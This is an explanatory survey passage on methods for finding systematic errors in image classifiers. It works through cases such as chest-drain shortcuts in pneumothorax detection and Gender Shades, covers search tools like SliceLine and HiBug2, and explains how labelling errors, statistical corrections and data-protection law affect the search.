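# What methods for finding systematic errors in vision models assume, and what each assumption costs

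## Systematic errors and what a search for them needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "minivan" or "collapsed lung". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of pictures in a test set that it labels correctly. Accuracy is an average, so it can stay high while the classifier does badly on one kind of picture. If a person can name what those pictures have in common, the failure is a systematic error. An example is a high rate of mistakes on minivans in snow.

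Researchers have built many methods to search for systematic errors, a problem that goes by several names, including slice discovery, blindspot discovery and hidden stratification. Every method needs something besides the model, and without it the search works less well or can't be run at all. This may be labels for weather or camera type, a test set that happens to contain the rare cases, a generator of realistic images, access to the model's internals, or people with hours to review the results.

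### The chest-drain case

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax and 13 other conditions in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" so that the team could score the two groups separately.

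The score was the AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. A perfect network scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. This network scored 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Cases with a drain dominated the overall score because they made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. But detection matters most for the patients without a drain, since those with one are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

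Newer models have the same weakness. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, and 0.226, far below chance, on images where they did not. They built the correlation into the training set on purpose, so this result shows how bad the problem can get but not how bad it usually is. Large pretrained image encoders did better in the same experiment but still had the problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six models trained on medical images and text together, and five of them did better on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax overall.

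The size of the measured gap depends on how the drains were labelled. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured only 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without for a classifier on top of one of those six models. But an automatic detector had labelled the drains in the disease-free images, and when the team checked five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" did contain one. Five images are a very small sample, but they are enough to make the small gap hard to trust.

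ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector before it could study the problem. The labels a dataset does have can also suggest the wrong cause. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) examined a known difference in pneumothorax performance between male and female patients. Once they balanced the data by chest drain, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A developer who had recorded patients' sex but not drains would have found a real gap and probably attributed it to the wrong cause. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the general point that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata (information attached to each image beyond its class label) that developers have.

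### Groups, slices and the performance gap

A group is all the images that fit a description, such as "X-rays with pneumothorax and no drain", whether or not anyone has labelled them. A slice is a set of images that a search method returns, which may be only part of a group or a mixture of several. An error slice is a slice on which the model is much less accurate than on the whole test set or class. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a model and a set of images and returns candidate error slices.

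Usage in the field is looser. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, for instance, treats "slice" and "subgroup" as interchangeable. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give an example that shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that searches for mistakes may return exactly the 10% that are misclassified. Accuracy on that slice is 0%, so a user who mistakes it for the whole subgroup will conclude that the classifier can never recognise a zebra next to a person.

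The performance gap therefore belongs to the group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define it as

Gap = (accuracy on all images) − (accuracy on the group)

and count the group as a true failure when the gap exceeds a threshold τ, for which they give 0.2, or 20 percentage points, as an example. In their study "all images" means all images of one class, such as every photo of a stop sign. That keeps a hard class from making each group inside it look like a discovery.

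*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares the group with the images outside it instead of with the whole test set, and requires a difference of 10 points. If the group makes up a fraction p of the images, the gap to the outside equals the gap to the whole divided by (1 − p). The two gaps are therefore nearly equal for a rare group, but the gap to the outside is twice as large when the group makes up half the test set.

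No formula fixes τ. The right value depends on how much harm a mistake does, so a hospital will want a lower threshold than someone sorting a photo album. A slice can also exceed the threshold by chance. If a model is wrong on 5% of images at random, about one in 44 slices of five images will contain two or more mistakes, an error rate of at least 40%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *GH-ESD* that a high error rate in a subgroup may come from noisy grouping and need not be systematic. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) rank the slices their method finds partly because some of them are only noise.

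### Why a model fails on one group

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failures and sorted them into three common causes: rare cases, spurious correlations and wrong labels.

A group may be rare in the training data, like night-time photos or patients with an unusual disease, so the model has few examples to learn from. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a mild case of this in a network for hip fractures, which caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 13% of the cases. Rare groups are not always harder, though. In another collection, of bone and joint X-rays, images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases but were easier than average, because metal is hard to miss. The same team lists subtle visual features as a separate cause, and the hip network did worst on fractures that a radiologist had marked as subtle, catching 90.0% of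 them.

Spurious correlation errors occur when a model learns a feature that goes along with the label in the training data, as in the chest-drain example. Similarly, a classifier trained on birds photographed mostly against the sky may detect birds in an empty sky.

The training labels may also be wrong more often for one group than for the rest. In the bone and joint collection, only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease had the "abnormal" label, and the network's AUROC on them was 0.76, compared with 0.91 for abnormal images as a whole. Wrong labels in the test set also distort the evaluation, because a correct answer then counts as a mistake.

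Each cause has a simple measure, and researchers use these measures to plant failures on purpose and see whether a search method can recover them. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, planted all three in chest X-ray classifiers:

| Cause | Measure | What Liu and colleagues planted |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | images of the class with the feature ÷ all images of the class | side views as 2% of the enlarged-heart cases |
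| Spurious correlation | correlation between label and feature | 0.7 between "no pneumothorax" and support devices such as tubes |
| Wrong labels | flipped labels ÷ images in the group | 30% of the labels on frontal views with a finding |

### Embeddings, vision-language models and levels of access

Pixels are a poor basis for grouping images, because two photos of the same minivan taken a step apart differ in almost every pixel. Most search methods therefore use an embedding, in which a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images close together. An ordinary clustering program can then group the images by distance. The network and its training determine which images count as similar. For example, an embedding may put all minivans together, whether or not there is snow in the picture.

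A vision-language model learns from images and text together. The best-known example in this field is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both map to the same embedding space. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts the networks to move the N true pairs closer together and the N² − N false pairs apart. With N at 32,768, a single step covers more than a billion false pairs. After training, a photo of a minivan in snow should lie near the words "a minivan in snow". A user can therefore search unlabelled images with a description, or find words that describe a cluster of images.

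Other vision-language models generate text, such as a caption for an image or an answer to a question about it. Zhang and colleagues ask such a model whether an image meets a described condition, then convert the relative weight it puts on "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1.

Vision-language models also make systematic errors. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four commercial models on eye-test charts in which a letter E points in one of four directions. Claude, in its default mode, read 76.3% of the letters correctly overall, but it read 100% correctly on the chart where every E pointed down and 0% on the chart where every E pointed up. Using it to label images by orientation would have introduced the same errors into the search.

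A user's options also depend on their access to the model. Black-box access only lets them submit images and read the outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the internal activations, the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change in an image or a weight would change the output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, and "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, code and documentation. Some search methods need the training set or influence over how the developer trains the model, and access to the weights provides neither. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models often get only black-box access.

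### The general procedure

Most searches go through five steps, and each step brings in its own requirements.

1. Obtain images. The usual source is a held-out labelled set: images with correct class labels that the developer did not use for training. It helps only if the rare cases are in it. The alternative is to make images, either from a text description or by changing one feature of an existing picture, and that takes a generator whose pictures are realistic enough to test on.
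2. Group them. Metadata can define the groups directly. Without metadata, a vision-language model can write attributes for each image, or an algorithm can cluster embeddings. The embedding may come from an outside model such as CLIP, which needs no special access, or from the model under test, which does.
3. Measure the error in each group. This takes the model's outputs and the correct labels. Black-box access is enough, but it does not make the labels free: Liu and colleagues need neither the classifier's internals nor its training data, and they still need the right answer for every image.
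4. Describe the group in words. A person looks at the slice, or a language-capable model does. The result is a hypothesis, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow".
5. Confirm the hypothesis on new images. Somebody has to find fresh images that fit the description and check that they do. Johnson and colleagues had 180 hypotheses to check, so they ranked candidate images with CLIP and then picked out by hand up to 40 matches for each. The step is easy to skip and risky to skip, because a slice whose images plainly belong together can still suggest a false hypothesis.

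Methods differ in whether they group images or describe them first. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes slice-then-tag methods, such as Domino (by Eyuboglu and colleagues), which cluster the failures and then look for words to describe them, from tag-then-slice methods, which describe every image and then look for groups on which the model performs poorly. Methods that generate images need a description before the images exist.

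### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer has 50,000 labelled test images and a classifier with an overall error rate of 5%, or 2,500 mistakes. One group, which nobody has labelled or thought of, makes up 0.1% of the images, or 50 images. The classifier's error rate on this group is 25%, so the expected number of mistakes is 12.5, compared with 2.5 at the overall rate. The accuracy gap is 95% − 75% = 20 percentage points, which exceeds a threshold of 0.1 and equals a threshold of 0.2.

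Ten extra mistakes barely change the overall error rate. If the developer reduced the group's error rate to the average, the overall rate would fall from 5% to 4.98%. Looking through mistakes at random is not much help either, since a sample of 100 misclassified images would contain, on average, 0.5 images from the group.

The problem would be easy if the developer had a label for the group, because a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time makes 12 or more mistakes on 50 images only about five times in a million. Without a label, the developer must try many candidate groups, and among a million groups of 50 images with a true error rate of 5%, about five would look this bad by chance. A search can reach that size with 200 yes-or-no attributes, which give 1.3 million combinations of three. Fresh images would distinguish the real group from the others, but if it makes up 0.1% of images, the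 developer would have to collect about 40,000 at random to get 40 from the group.

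## Metadata that people supply

If every test image is labeled for the feature that matters, a developer can easily find a systematic error by grouping the images by label and comparing error rates. It is harder to decide what to label, pay for the labels, and handle the many groups that even a few labels produce.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, applied this approach to three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify a face as male or female. Existing test sets included too few darker-skinned women to be much use. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, had only 22 among its 500 people (4.4%). The researchers therefore built a new test set from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

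Three people labelled each face for gender and for skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. The researchers chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker" because a skin type judged from a photo can easily be one step off.

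| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set and accounted for more than 60% of each product's mistakes. Neither the gender label nor the skin-type label would have shown this alone. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, so a developer who looked only at skin type would have wrongly attributed the errors to darker-skinned people in general.

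The labels show which group a model fails on, but not why. The European photos tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on South African members alone, where image quality was consistent and both skin groups were present. All of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. That makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but the researchers still don't attribute the errors entirely to skin colour, which may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

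### Searching combinations of attributes

Buolamwini and Gebru used two attributes, which gave four groups, few enough to read off a table. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 40 groups defined by one value, such as "snow" or "no snow", 760 defined by two values (190 pairs of attributes with four combinations each), and 9,120 defined by three (1,140 triples with eight combinations each). Groups defined by any number of these attributes total 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion.

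A developer can't avoid this by checking attributes one at a time. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, built an artificial dataset of 50,000 rows with ten random yes-or-no attributes and planted errors only where the first three attributes had the same value. Individually, those three attributes looked harmless, and several irrelevant ones looked worse by chance. Combining attributes also produces rarer groups. Three independent features that each appear in a tenth of the images occur together in 0.1% of them, or 50 images out of 50,000.

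Several programs search these combinations automatically. They take a table with one row per image, one column per attribute, and a column for the model's error. They were designed for data that already comes as a table, such as census records. Godfrey, Golab and colleagues point out in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (2025) that for images, somebody has to create the columns first, for instance by recording whether each photo of a room contains a chair. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies one of these programs, SliceLine, to image metadata, where a typical group is "male, and more than 90% hidden from view".

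**Slice Finder**, by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compares each group with all the other images. A group has to pass two tests. The difference must be statistically significant, and it must be large relative to the spread of the errors:

Effect size = √2 × (average loss in the group − average loss outside it) ÷ √(variance in the group + variance outside it)

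"Loss" here is a penalty for each wrong or unconfident answer. The 50-image group from the earlier example has a 25% error rate. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, the group's effect size is 0.58, above the 0.4 threshold that Chung and colleagues used in experiments.

Slice Finder starts with single attributes and adds one at a time. Once a group passes both tests, the program reports it and skips every smaller group inside it. This keeps the output short and favours large, simple groups, but it can miss the worst failures. On the Gender Shades figures for Microsoft, "darker skin" has an effect size of 0.50, so at a threshold of 0.4 Slice Finder would report darker-skinned people as a whole and never score darker women separately. Pastor and colleagues object to the rule because the gaps inside a group can't be inferred from the gap in the group as a whole. A smaller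 problem is that when an attribute has too many values, Slice Finder keeps the most frequent ones and puts the rest in an "other" bucket, so a rare camera model may disappear before the search begins.

**SliceLine**, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, gives every group a score and returns the K highest:

Score = α × (error rate in the group ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of all images ÷ number in the group − 1)

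The first part of the score rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small size, with α setting the balance. The search can skip most combinations without losing any of the top K, because adding an attribute never adds images or mistakes to a group. If "snow" has too few images, so does "snow and minivan". The program also calculates the best score that any combination within a group could reach, and skips them all if that score is too low for the top K.

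These settings determine whether SliceLine can report a rare group. By default, it ignores groups smaller than 1% of the data, with a floor of 32 rows. For 50,000 images, the minimum is 500, ten times the size of the example group. Lowering the minimum isn't enough, because SliceLine returns only groups with positive scores. At α = 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, the example group scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 999, or about −46, and its score would be negative even if the model were wrong on all 50 images. The user would also have to raise α above 0.996, and someone who doesn't know about the group has no particular reason to do that.

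**DivExplorer**, the program by Pastor and colleagues, leaves users to choose among the groups it finds. It needs only the correct labels and the model's answers, and its one required setting is the minimum group size. It returns every group above that size, with the gap between the group and the whole dataset and a statistic for how likely the gap is to be real. If the minimum is 0.1% or lower, the output will include the example group, possibly among thousands of others. To shorten the list, DivExplorer can drop any group whose gap barely changes when one of its attributes is removed. *Divisi* (2025) is more interactive. It runs a fast approximate search and displays the groups for users to re-rank and refine.

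Computing time is rarely the obstacle. *SliceLine* reports a maximum of 68 seconds on a standard census dataset, and *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), which searches in the same way as DivExplorer, reports about a dozen seconds for 100,000 groups. The search gets harder when attributes are correlated, because combinations of many attributes then stay large and are not pruned. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at combinations of three or four attributes on some datasets, and lowering the minimum group size made some of their searches more than ten times slower.

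### False alarms and the cost of preventing them

A statistical test at the 5% level wrongly flags about 5% of the groups in which nothing is wrong. As Chung and colleagues note, eight independent tests give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. If a model performed equally well on every group, testing all 9,120 three-way groups would raise about 456 false alarms. The groups overlap, so the alarms would come in clusters, but the expected number is the same.

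The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 9,120 groups, each group's p-value must fall below about 0.0000055. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. The table shows the effect on a group of 50 images, using an exact test on the number of mistakes and a normal error rate of 5%.

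| Test | Mistakes needed | Chance of detecting a true error rate of 25% | Chance of detecting a true error rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 of 50 | 99% | 78% |
| Bonferroni, 9,120 groups | 12 of 50 | 62% | 6% |

A developer who corrects for the whole search will miss the 25% group more than a third of the time and almost always miss the 15% group.

Less strict methods accept some false alarms but limit their share of the reported failures. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the results from most to least significant and relaxes the threshold down the list, so the tenth result only has to meet a threshold ten times as lenient as Bonferroni's. This helps when a model has many real failures but makes hardly any difference when it has only one.

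Both of these methods require the number of tests in advance, which isn't known in an interactive search, so Slice Finder uses a third method, α-investing. This method starts with a budget for false alarms, spends from it on each test and adds to it with each discovery. Chung and colleagues spend the whole available budget on each test, starting with the simplest and largest groups, because they assume that most true discoveries come early. Small groups defined by several attributes are last in line, when the budget may be gone.

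Sagadeeva and Boehm don't build a correction into SliceLine. They argue that a large minimum group size, a short list and a person checking the results already make false discoveries unlikely. This is convincing for large groups. In a group of 500 images with a true error rate of 5%, chance rarely moves the measured rate by more than three points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. But SliceLine gets this protection by ignoring small groups, which are often the ones a developer is worried about.

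Another option is to search half the images and test a short list of candidates on the other half. With 20 candidates, each would be tested at a significance level of 0.0025. The example group would have about 25 images in the second half and would need at least six mistakes to pass. A 25% error rate produces that many 62% of the time, which is no better than Bonferroni, and the group must also have made the short list. Only more images from the group would help much.

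### What the labels cost

Suppose a person needs 10 seconds to decide whether one attribute applies to one image. Labelling 50,000 images for that attribute takes 500,000 seconds, or about 139 hours. Labelling them for twenty attributes takes about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, while the search that uses the labels takes seconds or minutes.

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) report in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* that ImageNet-X adds sixteen human annotations, covering attributes such as pose, background and lighting, to every validation image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photos. For the 50,000 images, that makes 800,000 annotations, which would take about 2,200 hours at 10 seconds each, or less if annotators judge several attributes at once. Metzen and colleagues add that the number of images needed to cover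 every combination of attributes grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of images by covering, for example, every pair of attribute values at least once.

A developer can save time by labelling all the mistakes but only a sample of the correct answers. In the running example, labelling all 2,500 mistakes and 2,500 of the correct answers would take about 14 hours per attribute. The example group would account for about 12 of the mistakes and two of the correct answers. That imbalance is a warning sign, but two images are too few to estimate the group's error rate well. Vision-language models can also write the labels at much lower cost, but they make labelling errors.

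Label errors distort the results most for rare groups. Suppose annotators find all 50 images in the example group but also wrongly add 1% of the others, about 500 images. The group's measured error rate falls from 25% to 6.8% because most of the 550 labelled images don't belong to it, and the 20-point gap shrinks to less than two points.

Annotators can only guess a person's age, gender or ancestry from a photo. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, avoids most of this guessing by having the people pictured report their own pronouns, age and ancestry. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to this use, were paid and can withdraw their images later. The dataset also records details such as hairstyle, lighting and camera settings. Sony AI found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns,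 and used these extra labels to trace part of the difference to greater variety in hairstyles.

Collecting data this way limits its size. FHIBE averages about 24 people per country or area, so a group defined by country, age and pronouns may contain only one or two people. It also has about five images per person, which are weaker evidence than images of five different people.

### Legal limits on sensitive attributes

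European Union law places its tightest restrictions on some of the most important labels. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and can include scientific research with legal safeguards. Age and sex are not on the list, but they are still personal data, so processing them needs a legal basis. An ordinary photo of a face doesn't automatically fall under the prohibition, but adding an ethnicity label to it normally does. Skin type is less clear, because it can suggest ethnic origin without stating it.

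Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process these special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be adequate. It must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why the processing was necessary.

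That wording leaves out developers whose systems aren't high-risk and outside researchers who aren't the provider, so both would have to rely on the GDPR's own exceptions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader provision that would also cover other AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. Anyone planning to collect such labels should therefore use the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

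### Records that already accompany medical images

Hospitals routinely produce a lot of metadata. A medical image usually comes as a DICOM file, a standard format whose header records details such as the view and the equipment, and a radiologist often writes a report about the image. Liu and colleagues, who planted the failures in chest X-ray classifiers described earlier, tested how much these records help find systematic errors. They turned the header data into short sentences, used a medical vision-language model to convert the images, reports and sentences into embeddings, and clustered the embeddings with a version of Domino.

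They scored each slice by the fraction of its ten best-fitting images that belonged to the planted group. A perfect slice would score 1.0, and a random-looking one would score low.

| Information used | Spurious correlation | Rare cases | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Images and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
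| Reports and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All mistakes, without clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata alone did best on the rare cases because the planted group was side-view X-rays, and the header records the view. It was much less useful for support devices such as tubes. It did worst on wrong labels, although that planted group was also defined by the view. More than half of those runs produced no valid slice, apparently because images with other kinds of mistakes dominated the clusters. A clustering method may therefore not use the right attribute even when the metadata includes it. Counting mistakes by view directly would be a sensible first step.

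The scores are also somewhat inflated. Each run produced up to five slices, and the team reported the best one, but a user who doesn't already know the planted group can't tell which slice is best. The planted group made up 20% of every test set, so even groups described as "rare" were rare only in the training data.

The records also helped to explain the failures. Liu and colleagues looked for words that were more common in the records of an error slice than in those of correctly classified images. They found "tube" and "line" for the support devices, and "portable" for the frontal views with wrong labels. Portable X-ray machines typically take frontal images, a connection that a clinician would make quickly but that a developer without medical training might miss.

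### Groups that nobody thought to label

A search can only combine the attributes in the table, however good the labels are. In the chest-drain case, no search over age, sex and view would have returned "no drain".

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, show how easily this happens even in a carefully labelled dataset. They trained a gender classifier on FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 face images with labels for perceived age, race and gender. Then they searched for regions of high error in the classifier's internal representation, without using the labels. Some of the results matched existing labels, such as young children. Others were faces in profile and faces in shadow, and FairFace has no label for either. The team identified these themes by eye, so they are hypotheses more than measurements, but a table of age, race and gender could not have suggested them.

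d'Eon and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers keep checking sensitive groups that they already know about. There is a statistical reason to do so as well. A developer who names one group before looking at the results runs a single test and needs no correction for thousands of others. For 50 images with a true error rate of 25%, that raises the chance of detection from 62% to 99%.

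## Attributes written by vision-language models

A vision-language model can label every image with the attributes that a search over combinations needs. This takes hours, whereas people would need more than a year to label twenty attributes. A language model can also propose the attributes, and may include some that the developer would have missed, such as a face in profile. But even a low rate of labelling errors can hide a rare group.

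### HiBug2

*HiBug2* automates the whole process. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object (such as pose), the background (such as clutter) and the image as a whole (such as sharpness). It finds some by comparing pairs of images from the dataset, and others when prompted to say what makes the task hard, for example which features could make two similar classes easy to confuse.

The model then writes a fixed list of tags for each attribute and gives every image one tag from each list. HiBug, an earlier system from the same research group, had no such list. Its tags for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so pictures of similar people could end up in different groups.

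Next, a search program counts the images and errors for each combination of tags. It drops any combination with fewer than ten images, along with every more specific combination that includes it. It also removes combinations on which the tested model does better than on the broader group that contains them. For combinations of four attributes, this search is about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

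HiBug2 tested this on 850 photos of each of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. It counted a combination of three tags as an error slice if accuracy on it was at least 20 points below overall accuracy. It found 1,086 error slices for ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, and 499 for CLIP.

Many of these slices overlap, and a set of 4,250 photos can't contain a thousand separate faults. Retraining ResNet-18 on 20 extra images of white, sitting teddy bears raised its accuracy on that slice from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the remaining slices. Some of the slices are probably due to chance, since a classifier that is right 78% of the time will score at least 20 points lower on about 5% of ten-image slices.

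The slices are still useful for choosing new training data. Adding 500 images that matched the worst slices raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. Using the slices to choose images therefore added about two points.

HiBug2 can also suggest groups that the test set lacks, either by swapping a tag in a known error slice for a similar one or by asking GPT where the model is likely to fail. On the bear images, ResNet-18's accuracy was 7.6% lower than its overall accuracy for the swapped combinations and 18.4% lower for GPT's suggestions. Confirming a suggestion still requires labelled images of the group.

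HiBug2 argues that occasional tagging errors matter little because a few misplaced images don't change a slice's average. That is true of large slices, but in a rare group the misplaced images can outnumber the images that belong there.

### How labelling errors hide a rare group

A labeller's sensitivity is the share of a group's images that it labels as belonging to the group, and its specificity is the share of all other images that it correctly leaves out.

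The running example has 50 group images out of 50,000, with error rates of 25% inside the group and about 5% outside it. Suppose the labeller has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

- It finds 45 of the 50 group images, on which the classifier makes about 11 mistakes.
- It wrongly adds 1% of the other 49,950 images, or about 500, on which the classifier makes about 25 mistakes.
- The labelled set therefore has about 545 images and 36 mistakes, an error rate of about 7%.

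A random set of 545 images would contain about 27 mistakes, give or take five, so 36 would hardly stand out even if the developer had tested nothing else.

The earlier example, in which annotators found all 50 images in the group, showed that higher sensitivity barely helps. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help more, bringing the measured error rate to 14.5%, because specificity applies to the 49,950 images outside the group and sensitivity only to the 50 in it. The table shows the measured error rate for groups of different sizes, assuming a true error rate of 25% and a labeller with 90% sensitivity.

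| Group's share of the images | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| 1% | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 14% | 23% |

As a rule of thumb, the share of images outside a group that the labeller wrongly adds to it must be well below the group's share of the data. If a group makes up 0.1% of the images, a labeller that is right 99% of the time isn't accurate enough.

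### Correcting the measured error rate

A team at Fraunhofer IAIS tries to undo this effect in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They start from a list of attributes that safety experts consider relevant, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and whether something blocks the view. CLIP labels every pedestrian with a value for each attribute, and SliceLine searches single values and pairs of values for systematic errors. People then check 60 images for each value to estimate how often the labels are right.

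The correction uses four numbers. A is the error rate on images labelled as in the group, and B is the error rate on the rest. The labels are right for a share p of the first set and a share q of the second.

Corrected error rate = (A × q − B × (1 − p)) ÷ (p + q − 1)

A and B are both mixtures of the same two unknowns, the true error rates inside and outside the group, so two equations are enough to solve for both rates. If p + q is close to 1, the labels give almost no information about which images are in the group, and the method discards the slice.

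In the running example, A is 6.63%, B is 4.98%, p is 8.26% and q is 99.99%, and the formula gives the correct error rate of 25%. But the developer has to estimate p from 60 images, of which about five would really belong to the group. If the sample contained three, the corrected error rate would be 38%, and if it contained eight, 17%. Chance variation in A alone adds a standard error of about 13 points. The correction is therefore much more useful for common groups, such as the worst slices that the Fraunhofer team report for three street and railway models, which each contain 8% to 14% of the pedestrians.

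They tested the correction on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photos that people had already labeled with 40 attributes. The classifier should have answered "person" for every photo and did so for 94.4% of them. It often failed on people in hats, apparently because it took the hat to be the main object.

| People wearing hats | Measured error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 38% | 61% | 69% |
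| Young people | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| People without a beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

All the uncorrected rates were too low, and two of the corrected ones were too high. The Fraunhofer team argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it, but an overestimate can still lead developers to work on problems that are smaller than they look.

The formula also assumes that the classifier fails equally often on the group members that CLIP finds and the ones it misses. The team found that this isn't always true. One reason to doubt it is that a blurred or half-hidden pedestrian is hard for both models. An exact correction would need extra terms, but estimating them takes a lot of human labelling, so the method leaves them out.

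CLIP's labels also varied widely in quality. On the three street and railway datasets, 84% to 97% of its "female" labels were right, but only 42% to 69% of its "young" labels were. It recognised between 23% and 66% of the people in bright clothing. These figures exclude the smallest pedestrians, whom the team removed because neither people nor CLIP could label such pixelated images reliably. The search therefore can't find failures specific to distant pedestrians.

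### Hypotheses about single objects

Tags work less well for object detection, where a model has to find and outline each object. If the model misses one of twenty cars in a street photo, a tag for the whole photo does little to explain the mistake. Tags also omit the relations between objects. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify what is in front of the bicycle.

GH-ESD, by Zhang and colleagues at Apple, replaces tags with full descriptions, called hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model writes some hypotheses from general knowledge of what makes the task hard and others from captions of objects in a sample of the dataset. A vision-language model receives an image, the coordinates of one object and a hypothesis, and produces the yes-or-no score between 0 and 1 described earlier.

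GH-ESD doesn't compare a slice's error rate with a fixed threshold. It tests whether errors become more common as the score rises:

1. Keep the objects that score above 0.5 and sort them by score.
2. Move a window along the sorted list and fit a straight line to score and error within each position.
3. Accept the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

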